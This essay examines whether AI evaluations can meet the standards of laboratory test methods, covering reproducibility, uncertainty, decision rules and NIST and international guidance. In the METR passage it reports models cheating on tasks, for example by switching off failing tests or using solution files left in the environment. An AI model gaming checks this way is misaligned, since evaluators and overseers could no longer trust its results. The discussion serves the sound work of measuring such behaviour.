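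The food, toy and steel industries have long used test methods, which are written procedures precise enough for different bodies to obtain comparable results. Current AI evaluations fall short of this in several ways. Better record-keeping would fix some of these shortcomings, but others come from a conflict between what a standard requires and what makes an AI test informative.

### What a test method must supply

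ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), usually called ISO/IEC 17025, sets out what a test body needs to produce valid results. Regulators, customers and accreditation bodies use it to judge whether a test body is competent. Countries accept each other's test results more readily when the bodies that produced them follow it.

ISO 5725, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, explains how to find out whether a measurement method's results are right on average and how widely they scatter. Its examples of things to test are gases, liquids, powders and solid objects.

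These standards and the practice around them ask for five things that matter here:

- a defined quantity, so that everyone measures the same thing
- a fixed procedure that another body can follow
- a stated uncertainty, which tells the reader how far off the result might be
- agreement between bodies, established by experiment
- a decision rule, which says how to allow for uncertainty when declaring that a product meets a requirement.

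Eurachem/CITAC's *Guide to Quality in Analytical Chemistry* (2026) explains that chemists who invent a method have to validate it, which means showing by systematic study that it is fit for its purpose. (The British science and technology department, which UK AISI belongs to, supported part of the work on the new edition.) They describe the method and the quantity being measured unambiguously, decide how good the results need to be, and run experiments to see whether the method achieves that. The written method must give its scope, its limitations and figures such as how closely repeated results agree. Another organisation that adopts a published standard method can skip most of this work but still has to verify that its own staff and equipment can achieve the stated performance.

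Most AI evaluations end once the team that built the test has run it on a few models and published the scores. Nobody then checks whether a second team, working only from the written description, would get the same result.

### Defining the quantity

"Cyber capability" is too vague to measure, because it could mean finding a flaw in a program, exploiting a known flaw, or taking over a company's network without help. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to write down a precise definition before they start, say what it leaves out, and measure each skill separately.

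Even a narrow definition leaves many details unspecified. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint, Costa (2026) writes an AI test score with seven subscripts for the model, the benchmark, the benchmark's version, the prompting or agent procedure, the computing budget, the judge that marks the answers, and the date. Changing any of the other six may change the score even if the model stays the same.

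Chemists call quantities like this "operationally defined", because they have no meaning apart from the procedure for measuring them. Eurachem/CITAC gives the example of lead in the paint on a toy. A European toy-safety standard specifies how to extract the lead, and a different extraction would give a different number. The legal limit therefore applies to the lead that this procedure extracts.

An AI score could be defined in the same way, as the share of a given set of tasks that a model completes with a named harness, a fixed budget and a fixed scoring rule. Two bodies that followed the procedure would be measuring the same thing. But this definition doesn't establish construct validity. The toy procedure is useful because it imitates what happens when a child swallows paint, and an AI procedure needs similar evidence that its score reflects what a real attacker or customer could do with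 the model.

A method also needs trueness, which ISO defines as how close the average of many results comes to a true or accepted reference value. Chemists can buy a reference material with a certified lead content and check whether their method measures it correctly. No model with a certified level of cyber skill is available, so AI testers have to rely on the benchmark's answer key, which can be wrong.

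OpenAI had found this problem in SWE-bench Verified before it audited SWE-bench Pro. In February 2026 it examined 138 of the older benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Running a faulty benchmark more often doesn't help, because the same correct solutions fail each time, so the scores can agree closely and still be wrong.

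An open-weight model, which anyone can download, could give test bodies part of the benefit of a reference material. A standards body could choose one and publish the score that several careful teams obtained with it. A new test body would run that model on its own equipment before testing others, and a score far from the published one would point to a fault in its set-up. Unlike a comparison with the developer's own scores, this check wouldn't depend on how well the developer had tested the model. It still couldn't show that the answer key was right, since every team would be using the same key.

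### A fixed procedure or the model's best performance

Many published evaluations lack the details that another team would need to repeat them. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and checked them for a few basic settings, such as the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's word choice is. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. For tests of AI agents, every result lacked a record of the evaluation plan and its limits.

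For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outside party had reported results for, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Reuel and colleagues took much of their data from leaderboards and automatic converters, so some settings may appear in documents that their system didn't capture. The figures also cover only published information, and an AI lab's engineers may have a complete internal record.

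Academic papers have similar gaps. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Only 18.4% of those they could read in full gave the date of the test. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Without these details, a reader can't repeat the test and may not know which product the result describes.

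Authors could fix all of this with a short checklist, and Gringras and Salahshoor propose one with 13 items. Deciding what the procedure should be is much harder. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize, puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments where it has to work out the rules by acting. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model during a long task.

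ARC Prize published both scores on the same day, so the 37-point difference didn't come from an improvement between versions of Astra. If a regulator had set a limit of 80%, the choice of harness would have determined whether Astra exceeded it.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models. If each company supplies its own harness, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from better software around it. Freezing the harness also lets a test body compare this year's models with last year's, and lets a body in another country repeat the tests.

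But a frozen harness can seriously understate what a model can do. Astra failed more than a third of the benchmark with the standard harness, but OpenAI's customers could get it to complete nearly all of it with the right tools. If the benchmark had measured a dangerous skill, understating Astra's ability would have been the worst kind of mistake for a safety test. A common harness may also be unfair, because it may suit the way one company trains its models and put another's at a disadvantage.

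The Network deals with this by separating how answers are marked from how they are produced. Testers should always mark every model's answers the same way, but how far they should standardise the prompts and settings depends on what they want to know. They need to keep everything else the same when testing whether one prompt works better than another, but can use whatever prompt gets the best performance from a model when testing what it is capable of.

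This is sensible advice, but it leaves the second kind of test without a fixed procedure. Standardising the effort could provide one. The method could give each test body the same number of working days and attempts and the same computing budget, and require a record of everything it tried. The Network already asks for such a record, including the settings that testers discarded. Test bodies would still differ in skill, so their results would vary more than with a frozen harness.

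A search for a model's best performance also gives stronger evidence when it succeeds than when it fails. If one body gets a model to complete a dangerous task, the model can do it, whatever other bodies found. If a body fails, a more skilful one may still succeed later. A standard for dangerous capabilities might therefore require two scores, one from a frozen harness for comparison and one from a determined attempt to elicit the model's best performance. A cautious regulator would act on the higher score.

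### How to count the answers

A reasonable change to a test's scoring rule can make a large difference to the result, even though the rule looks like the easiest part of the test to standardise. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours on the same tasks, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated.

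Cheating here means getting the score without doing the task. The Network's examples include searching for the answers online, switching off a test that would have failed, and finding a solution file left in the testing environment. A tester can count such an attempt as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. The success rate is lowest with the first option and highest with the last.

There is a case for each rule. Counting the attempt as a failure seems right because the model didn't do the work. Leaving it out avoids guessing whether the model would have solved the task honestly without the short cut. Counting it as a success makes sense if the tester cares only whether the model reaches a goal by any means, as someone worried about hacking might. A standard would have to choose one rule for each purpose, or require the scores under all three.

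The largest of METR's estimates was about 24 times the smallest, but the scoring rule probably wasn't the only reason for the difference. METR had warned in May that its tasks couldn't give reliable values above 16 hours. The two higher estimates were far above that limit, where a few attempts on the longest tasks can change the result a lot.

The score also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Suppose a model completes a task in 30% of attempts, and one attempt doesn't affect the next. A tester who reports the average will publish 30%, while one who allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works will expect a success rate of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A single attempt will usually fail, but the ten-attempt figure may be more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

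Many tests also use a language model to mark the answers, because long pieces of writing are hard for an ordinary program to check. Different judge models may give different marks to the same answers. The Network advises testers to compare the judge model's marks with human marks on a representative sample. A full test method would also specify the judge model, its version and its instructions, and include a plan for when the company that provides the model withdraws it.

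### Uncertainty and pass marks

A model that completes a task today may fail it tomorrow. The Network warns that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, which removes deliberate randomness, because of how the provider's servers group requests. A score from a handful of attempts is therefore an estimate, and the reader needs to know how uncertain it is.

UK AISI gave two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts each at a simulated attack on a computer network. The earlier checkpoint completed the attack three times and the later one six times. The observed success rate doubled from 30% to 60%, but ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish that the underlying rate doubled.

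A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with what the testers saw. The simplest way to calculate one works badly with only ten attempts, so statisticians often use a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the middle of the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

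and the distance from the middle to either end is

*z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For three successes in ten, the middle of the interval is (0.3 + 0.192) ÷ 1.384, or 0.356. The distance to either end is 1.96 × √(0.021 + 0.0096) ÷ 1.384, or 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For six successes in ten, the same steps give a middle of 0.572 and a distance of 0.260, so the interval runs from about 31% to 83%.

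The two intervals mostly overlap. If the checkpoints were equally good at the attack, and a total of nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance would still produce a gap of at least three successes between them about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint may well be better, but these attempts don't show that it is.

Suppose a regulator had set a limit of 50%, above which a model needed extra safeguards. Both intervals contain 50%, so neither result shows which side of the limit the model is on. More generally, ISO says that a test hasn't established a real difference between a result and a specified value if random error could explain the gap.

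The regulator still has to act, which is why a method needs a decision rule. Three possible rules give three different outcomes:

| Decision rule | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the observed rate with 50% and ignore the uncertainty | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| Require safeguards only if the whole interval is above 50% | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| Require safeguards unless the whole interval is below 50% | Safeguards | Safeguards |

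The second rule requires the regulator to prove that the model is dangerous, and the third requires the developer to prove that it isn't. Which rule is better depends on whether it is worse to restrict a harmless model or to release a dangerous one, and on who should bear the consequences of a weak test. Statistics can't answer either question. The third rule gives the developer a reason to pay for more attempts, while under the second the developer may prefer a small, inconclusive test.

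ISO/IEC defines the term "decision rule" for test bodies, and ILAC (2021), guidance from the international association of accreditation bodies, covers how to evaluate and report uncertainty in all kinds of testing. The Network also tells testers to report uncertainty, with standard errors or confidence intervals, but its guide doesn't cover how to interpret results. A body that followed all of its advice would have a well-documented score but no rule for turning it into a pass or a fail.

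More attempts would narrow the intervals. Sixty successes in 100 attempts would give an interval of about 50.2% to 69.1%, just above the limit. But that would take ten times as many attempts at a long task, and computing costs would rise in proportion. The interval would still cover only the variation between attempts on that particular simulated network. To draw conclusions about company networks in general, UK AISI would need to test the model on a range of them, and some might be much harder than others.

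### Agreement between test bodies

A confidence interval from one test body does not account for differences between its methods and those of other bodies. Its engineers may have set a shorter time limit, or chosen a provider that serves a slightly degraded version of the model. Because these choices are the same on every run, the body's results can agree closely with one another and still differ from other bodies' results.

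ISO 5725 keeps these two kinds of variation apart. Repeatability describes the scatter when one body repeats a test under the same conditions, and reproducibility describes the scatter when different bodies run it. If *s*ᵣ is the standard deviation within a body and *s*_L the standard deviation between bodies, the total for a single result from a randomly chosen body is *s*_R, where

*s*_R² = *s*_L² + *s*ᵣ².

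On a hypothetical benchmark scored from 0 to 100, repeated runs by one body might have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the differences between bodies a standard deviation of 5 points. Then *s*_R² would be 25 + 4 = 29, and *s*_R would be about 5.4 points.

Two bodies' results each carry their own error, so the difference between them varies more than either result does, by a factor of √2. About 95% of differences will be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × *s*_R, or roughly 2.8 × *s*_R. Here that is 2.8 × 5.4, or about 15 points. ISO calls this kind of figure the reproducibility limit.

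So if one body in this example gave a model 62 and another gave it 75, neither has necessarily made a mistake. Two results from the same body should usually be within 5.6 points of each other. A company that failed with the first body could reasonably ask for a second opinion, and a dishonest company could keep asking until it found a body that gave it a pass.

The example also shows that money is better spent on writing a tighter procedure than on repeating the test. Even if each body ran the test so many times that its own scatter fell to zero, the limit would drop only from 15 points to 14, because most of the disagreement comes from differences between bodies. Free elicitation has the further drawback of adding to these differences, because it lets every body do something different.

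Nobody can estimate *s*_L for most AI tests, because only one party has run them. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party. Of 181 groups of results in which different organisations had reported the same metric, 94 contained differences of more than 5%. That proportion is worrying, but it comes from a small and unusual part of the collection. Among all pairs that more than one party had reported, only 7.2% showed a difference that large. Reuel and colleagues also used the same 5% threshold everywhere and did not allow for chance. In the hypothetical example above, a gap of 5 points would not be unusual.

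ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) describes a direct way to find out. Several test bodies follow the same written method, and each measures the same sample several times. Statisticians check for outliers, then calculate how much the results vary within and between bodies. For an AI test, perhaps ten bodies could each run a benchmark five times on the same model. They should spread the runs over several days, since IUPAC's *Protocol for design of method-performance studies*, written for chemists, counts variation between days as part of the variation within a body.

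AI testers would have one advantage over chemists, because a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can be copied exactly, while two jars of flour are never quite identical. The advantage disappears when testing bodies reach the model through the developer's servers, because the developer can change the model or its settings between one body's test and the next. The developer would then have to promise to keep one version unchanged until every body had finished.

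The standard doesn't fit every AI test, because it is meant for results on a continuous scale that roughly follow a normal distribution. A percentage from several hundred tasks can come close enough, unless the model passes or fails nearly all of them. A single yes-or-no result, such as whether a model got into a network, needs different statistics. ISO also intended the basic experiment for procedures that several bodies already use regularly, but it allows a preliminary estimate for newer methods, so AI testers don't have to wait for a finished standard.

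### Short-lived tests and hidden questions

A method for measuring lead can last for decades, but AI benchmarks become less useful as models improve. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer distinguish between the best models. That took about 14 months, and ISO committees usually need longer to publish a standard.

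The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch issued a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Scores on the old and new versions aren't directly comparable.

Chemists also replace their methods. Eurachem/CITAC tells test bodies to withdraw an obsolete method but keep a copy, and to establish how its results differ from those of the new one, so that people can still compare old data with new. AI testers can make the same comparison by running the same models on both versions of a test. Costa compared seven models' scores on two versions of METR's time-horizon test. Each time the old score doubled, the new one rose about 2.3-fold, so no single multiplier would convert the old scores to the new ones.

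Seven models are too few for a reliable estimate, and the plausible range for that increase ran from just over double to about 2.6 times. Costa calculated that detecting a 10% departure from a simple correction would take about 31 shared models. A standards body would therefore have to plan the overlap in advance and pay to test many older models.

Benchmarks also fail when models have been trained on the questions, which is partly why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. The usual protection is to keep the questions private, as the Network recommends. But a formal standard has to be open so that any test body can follow it, and a developer whose model fails can fairly ask what the test involved. Questions printed in the standard would soon end up in companies' training data.

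Hidden questions are also harder to check. Epoch kept most of FrontierMath's problems private, which protected them from contamination but left fewer people able to find the mistakes. A private benchmark can still become too easy as models get better at mathematics.

A possible answer is to standardise the procedure but not the questions. In chemistry, the method for measuring lead is public, but the test body doesn't know how much lead is in the sample. ISO/IEC defines proficiency testing as checking test bodies' performance by comparing their results. The organisers of these tests can send out samples whose contents only they know.

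An AI standard of this kind would specify who may write questions and what qualifications they need. It would set how many independent experts must solve each question before it goes into the test, and what share of faulty questions would make the test unusable. OpenAI's audits suggest that this limit on faulty questions would have disqualified both coding benchmarks. The standard would also specify the harness, the scoring rule, the number of attempts, the decision rule and when to retire a set of questions, for instance once the best models score above 90%. A trusted organisation could then hold the questions and replace them regularly without sending the standard back to a committee.

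Developers and outside experts would need a way to challenge questions they couldn't see in advance. The organisation could show them a few retired questions each year, or let independent reviewers inspect the live set under a confidentiality agreement. That would also make it easier for foreign test bodies to accept results from a private benchmark such as DualChem.

This approach adds a new source of disagreement because different sets of questions will never be equally hard. If test bodies in Germany and Japan use different sets, part of the gap between their scores will come from the questions. School examiners deal with the same problem each year by repeating some questions from one year's paper in the next. An AI test could do the same, though each reuse risks leaking the shared questions.

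Testing a model through the developer's servers can itself leak the test, because the developer receives every question. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions or train on them, but the test body can't easily check that it has complied. Running the model on the test body's own computers would avoid this, but the developer would have to hand over a copy of its most valuable property.

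## How much of the labs' practice appears in government guidance?

Officials who write guides to testing AI models recommend many practices that AI labs also use, but they rarely credit a lab for them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists 27 sources in its July 2026 guide, only one of which has a lead author from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The labs may have had more influence than this suggests, because officials learn from them in private conversations they can't cite.

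### NIST AI 800-2

On 30 January 2026 the US centre published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It is voluntary guidance for technical staff who test AI systems at developers, companies that use the models, or outside testing organisations. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices reflect the centre's experience of testing frontier models with "leading U.S. AI organizations", as well as measurement research at NIST and elsewhere.

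That is an official acknowledgement that work with industry shaped the text, but it doesn't name the organisations or link any practice to one of them. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely sources, because they were the only labs whose testing agreements the centre had announced when the draft came out. "AI organizations" could also include companies such as Scale AI, which already had a research agreement with the centre.

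The draft has three parts and a glossary. The first part covers what to measure and which benchmark to use. For example, NIST says evaluators should decide whether they care about a model's typical behaviour or its best or worst behaviour, which may matter more when the stakes are high. NIST also explains which questions suit an automated benchmark and which need another kind of test.

The second part covers the test itself. NIST gives four principles for designing it: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, costs should stay under control, and evaluators should optimise the model's performance where their purpose requires it. "Performance optimisation" is NIST's name for capability elicitation. This part also covers settings, such as the number of attempts at each question, and how to track results and find bugs. OpenAI's audits of the two SWE-bench versions are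 a large-scale example of such debugging.

The third part covers analysis and reporting. NIST advises evaluators to state their uncertainty, to consider publishing results for each question as well as the average, and to claim only what the test can support. It also suggests releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did.

NIST describes some practices as "emerging", including releasing transcripts and measuring worst-case behaviour, and it asked readers which others belonged in that group. An emerging practice is easier to trace to its source than an established one, because only a few organisations would have been using it, while NIST could have learned an established practice from any of hundreds.

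Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) identifies three of the works that NIST cites, all written by NIST itself: its AI Risk Management Framework, its guidance on the misuse of AI models, and a technical note on expressing measurement uncertainty. A measurement agency would naturally start from its own publications, so these references are little evidence of how much it took from the labs.

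The comment period closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST said it didn't plan to publish the comments. A final version seems not to have appeared by July, when the Network was still citing the initial draft. In September, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a paper on small AI evaluations, still described the advice from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute as "proposed guidelines".

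The paper presenting the evalstats software cites these guidelines as part of a wider call for better statistics, which the software is meant to help evaluators answer. The paper found that almost none of the existing tools for small evaluations measured uncertainty. It shows that official advice has reached people who build testing tools, but it doesn't show that any test body has followed AI 800-2.

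Government buyers could also adopt the guidance, and NIST hopes better evaluations will inform their decisions. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the centre had begun working on AI evaluation in March with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Edwards didn't report that this work used AI 800-2.

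### Miller's method for benchmark scores

The statistics of benchmark scores are useful for tracing a lab's influence, because a lab scientist published a method well before NIST did. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (November 2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic argued that AI researchers should analyse evaluations as other scientists analyse experiments. He treated a benchmark's questions as a sample from a "super-population", the much larger set of questions it could have included.

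Miller's first recommendation was to report a standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment with a new sample of questions. The ordinary standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. If a model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly, the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49, and the standard error is 0.49 ÷ √200, or about 3.5 percentage points.

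This calculation assumes that results on different questions are unrelated, which isn't true of many benchmarks. A reading test may include five questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all five wrong. Other benchmarks include the same question in several languages. In both cases, 200 questions provide less information than 200 unrelated ones would.

A clustered standard error corrects for this by treating related questions as a group. For each question, the evaluator takes the difference *d* between its score and the model's average. The evaluator then adds up the differences within each cluster, squares each cluster's total and adds the squares:

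SE² = (1/*n*²) × Σ (total of *d* within a cluster)²

If a model tends to get all the questions in a cluster right or all of them wrong, the differences in that cluster have the same sign and add up to a large total. If the results are unrelated, the differences partly cancel out. With one question per cluster, the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

Suppose the 200 questions come from 40 passages with five questions each, and scores on the same passage have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large as the ordinary formula gives, so the standard error rises by a factor of √3, from 3.5 points to 6.0. Miller found that on some popular benchmarks the clustered error was more than three times the ordinary one. A developer that ignores clustering can therefore report an improvement that could easily be due to chance.

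He also recommended comparing two models question by question when they take the same test. The models usually do badly on many of the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 3.5 points and their question scores have a correlation of 0.5. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of 4.9 points if they are treated as unrelated, but 3.5 if the models are compared question by question. The question-by-question comparison can therefore detect a smaller improvement with the same number of questions.

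Outsiders can use these methods only if they have the score for each question. They can't tell from a published average of 60% whether the mistakes came in clusters or whether two models failed on the same questions. Publishing the score for each question, which NIST advises considering, would let a test body check a lab's statistics without access to the model.

### What NIST AI 800-3 adds

On 19 February 2026, NIST published AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to NIST's *New Report*, evaluators often report a single accuracy figure without saying whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model performs on the questions in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is how well it would perform across the wider set of similar questions.

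The estimates of these two quantities may be almost the same, but their uncertainty differs. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and a model has a 90% chance of answering each of the first 100 correctly and a 30% chance for each of the rest. Its benchmark accuracy is 60%, but a measured score can differ from 60% because of chance on individual attempts. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, each attempt has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.09 for the first 100 questions and 0.21 for the rest, so the average is 0.15.

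Generalised accuracy has a second source of uncertainty, because the authors could have written an easier or harder set of questions. Each question's chance of success is 0.3 away from the average of 0.6, so the variance between questions is 0.3² = 0.09. With *n* questions and *K* attempts at each, the variances are

benchmark accuracy: 0.15/(*nK*)

generalised accuracy: 0.09/*n* + 0.15/(*nK*).

For the 200 questions, these formulas give the following standard errors:

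| Attempts at each question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 2.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 2.1 points |

With enough attempts, an evaluator can remove all doubt about how the model performs on these 200 questions, but needs a larger benchmark to learn more about how it would perform on questions that nobody has written.

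The ordinary standard error, which Miller recommended for unrelated questions, is 3.5 points in the first row. NIST considers it valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The more dangerous mistake is to run a small benchmark many times, calculate a tiny standard error for benchmark accuracy, and then use it to support a claim about a model's ability in chemistry or programming in general. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

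NIST also demonstrated a technique called a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM). A GLMM explains each answer by the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. In a simple version,

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty,

where *p* is again the chance of a correct answer. An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 27% chance on one with a difficulty of 2. The logarithm keeps every predicted chance between 0 and 100%. "Mixed" means that the evaluator estimates some quantities, such as each AI model's ability, as fixed numbers, but treats others, such as the difficulties, as random draws from a common distribution.

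NIST applied the method to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual questions). On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave similar scores to simple averages but narrower confidence intervals for generalised accuracy. The intervals can be narrower because the GLMM uses information about the questions that a simple average leaves out.

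The GLMM also showed that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Different questions may be hard for models than for people, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people.

A simple average can also hide differences in how a model fails. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and the other with logical arguments to check. On the table task, their results varied more between questions but were more consistent when they repeated the same question than on the logic task. A company using such a model could identify the kinds of table question the model often gets wrong and send them to a person, but it would find it harder to predict which logical arguments the model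 would get wrong.

These benefits depend on extra assumptions. The simple formula above assumes that a question is equally difficult for every AI model, but a leaked question is much easier for a model that has trained on it. NIST says a GLMM provides ways to check some of its assumptions. A test body would need someone who knows how to run those checks, whereas anyone with a spreadsheet can calculate a clustered standard error.

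### Did NIST take its statistics from Anthropic?

NIST and Miller both treat benchmark questions as a sample from a larger population of possible questions, and both recommend repeated attempts to reduce random variation. Miller concentrates on that larger population and corrects the standard errors of simple averages. NIST also treats performance on the fixed benchmark as worth measuring in itself, with its own error calculation, and goes beyond averages to estimate how able each AI system is and how difficult each question is.

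NIST's announcement doesn't mention Miller or any other author, but it says the report reviews and expands existing methods, which could well include his. Agencies don't usually list references in an announcement, so the omission is only weak evidence that NIST ignored him.

The similarities are also weak evidence that NIST learned from Miller. Survey statisticians were using superpopulations, and economists were clustering their standard errors, long before anyone tested a language model. Miller brought these ideas together for people who run AI evaluations, but NIST's statisticians could have found them in the same textbooks.

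UK AISI, another government body, had already come closer to NIST's approach. In 2025 its scientists published HiBayES, a framework that applies hierarchical statistical models to AI evaluations. Like GLMMs, these models separate variation between questions or groups of questions from variation within them. NIST might have learned from HiBayES, Miller, both or neither. It says that GLMMs are an established technique in other fields, but that few AI evaluators use them.

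A citation would show that NIST's staff had read Miller's paper, but they might have found it after choosing their method. Dated drafts or meeting notes would be better evidence of influence, especially if they showed that the text changed after a conversation with Anthropic.

The lack of a citation can be equally misleading. If an OpenAI engineer warned the US centre that a particular server setting lowered a model's scores, officials might turn the warning into general advice. They could reasonably leave out the source, because the conversation may have been confidential and the advice would apply to every company.

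### The Princeton comment on reliability

The Princeton researchers supported the draft's structure but argued that it concentrated too much on accuracy. They asked NIST to also cover whether a system fails predictably and how much damage its mistakes cause, which most evaluations neglect. A company that lets an AI agent issue refunds, for example, needs to know both of these things as well as how often the agent handles refunds correctly.

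Princeton University based its comment on a study of 14 frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and 12 measures of reliability. The researchers grouped the measures into four properties, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and industrial control:

- consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
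- robustness: whether it copes with changed wording, altered data or a failed connection
- predictability: whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety: whether it respects limits on its actions, and how serious its violations are.

An average success rate doesn't show how consistently an agent completes each task. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of 100 tasks on average. The first always completes the same 70, while the second has a 70% chance on every task. If both attempt every task five times, the first will succeed all five times on 70 tasks, and the second on only about 17, because 0.7⁵ is 0.168. A company could rely on the first agent for those 70 tasks, but it couldn't safely leave any task to the second.

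The researchers ran each task five times and recommended that NIST make repeated runs a basic requirement. NIST's draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. The researchers also wanted evaluators to reword instructions without changing their meaning. In their tests, agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a service that stopped responding, but failed when someone phrased a request differently.

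Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers called their findings preliminary and noted that they had used a limited set of benchmarks. Five runs per task also give only a rough measure of consistency, because an agent with a 70% chance of success will succeed in all five runs about 17% of the time and look perfectly consistent.

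They described reliability as independent of capability, but at least one of their properties, consistency, depends partly on accuracy. An agent that succeeds on 99% of attempts can't be very inconsistent, because it has so few failures. Measuring consistency is therefore most informative for agents with middling accuracy. The severity of failures is easier to separate from accuracy, since one mistaken deletion of a company's database can outweigh thousands of correct refunds.

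In the comment, the researchers also advised NIST to warn that grading errors can distort reliability scores more than accuracy scores. Some answer keys in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, were wrong, so an agent that was rightly confident in a correct answer could lose marks and look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks they had checked, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

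Testing all of this would cost more, because five runs of each task under four versions of the instructions would take 20 times as many attempts as a single pass. NIST could reasonably keep AI 800-2 focused on capability and write separate guidance on reliability. But a company that relied on AI 800-2 alone might then deploy an accurate but erratic agent without supervision.

NIST has made no known public reply to the comment. Its earlier publication, AI 800-3, had already provided part of what the researchers wanted, because the GLMMs it describes can separate inconsistency on one question from differences between questions. The International Network later cited the researchers' paper on agent reliability, but only as further reading on a subject its guide does not cover. The paper had been available since February, so officials may have found it without seeing the comment.

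### The International Network's guide

In July 2026 the Network completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network completed it alongside a members' meeting in Seoul, which industry leaders and civil-society organisations also attended. Labs may well have discussed the guide with officials there, but the text was essentially complete by then.

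NIST's influence on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is much easier to show. The Network says that its guide builds on NIST's draft, AI 800-2, and the guide refers readers to that draft ten times in the main text. The guide also adopts three of NIST's four design principles: comparability, resemblance to real use, and cost control. It covers the fourth, performance optimisation, in a long separate section under the name "capability elicitation".

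That section draws heavily on UK AISI. The Network cites the institute's elicitation protocol for the method of dividing test questions into three sets, and again for more detail on prompts and settings. It also links to a UK AISI article on how larger testing budgets raise success rates in cyber tasks. A reader can trace the three-way division from the Network's text to the published protocol, which comes from a government body, although one whose senior scientists include former lab staff.

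The Network also recommends software from its members' countries, suggesting UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot for finding existing benchmarks, running tests and keeping records. For further advice on testing agents, it cites the *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations* from METR, the non-profit evaluator. It doesn't reproduce METR's procedure, so this is weaker uptake than its use of UK AISI's three-way division of questions.

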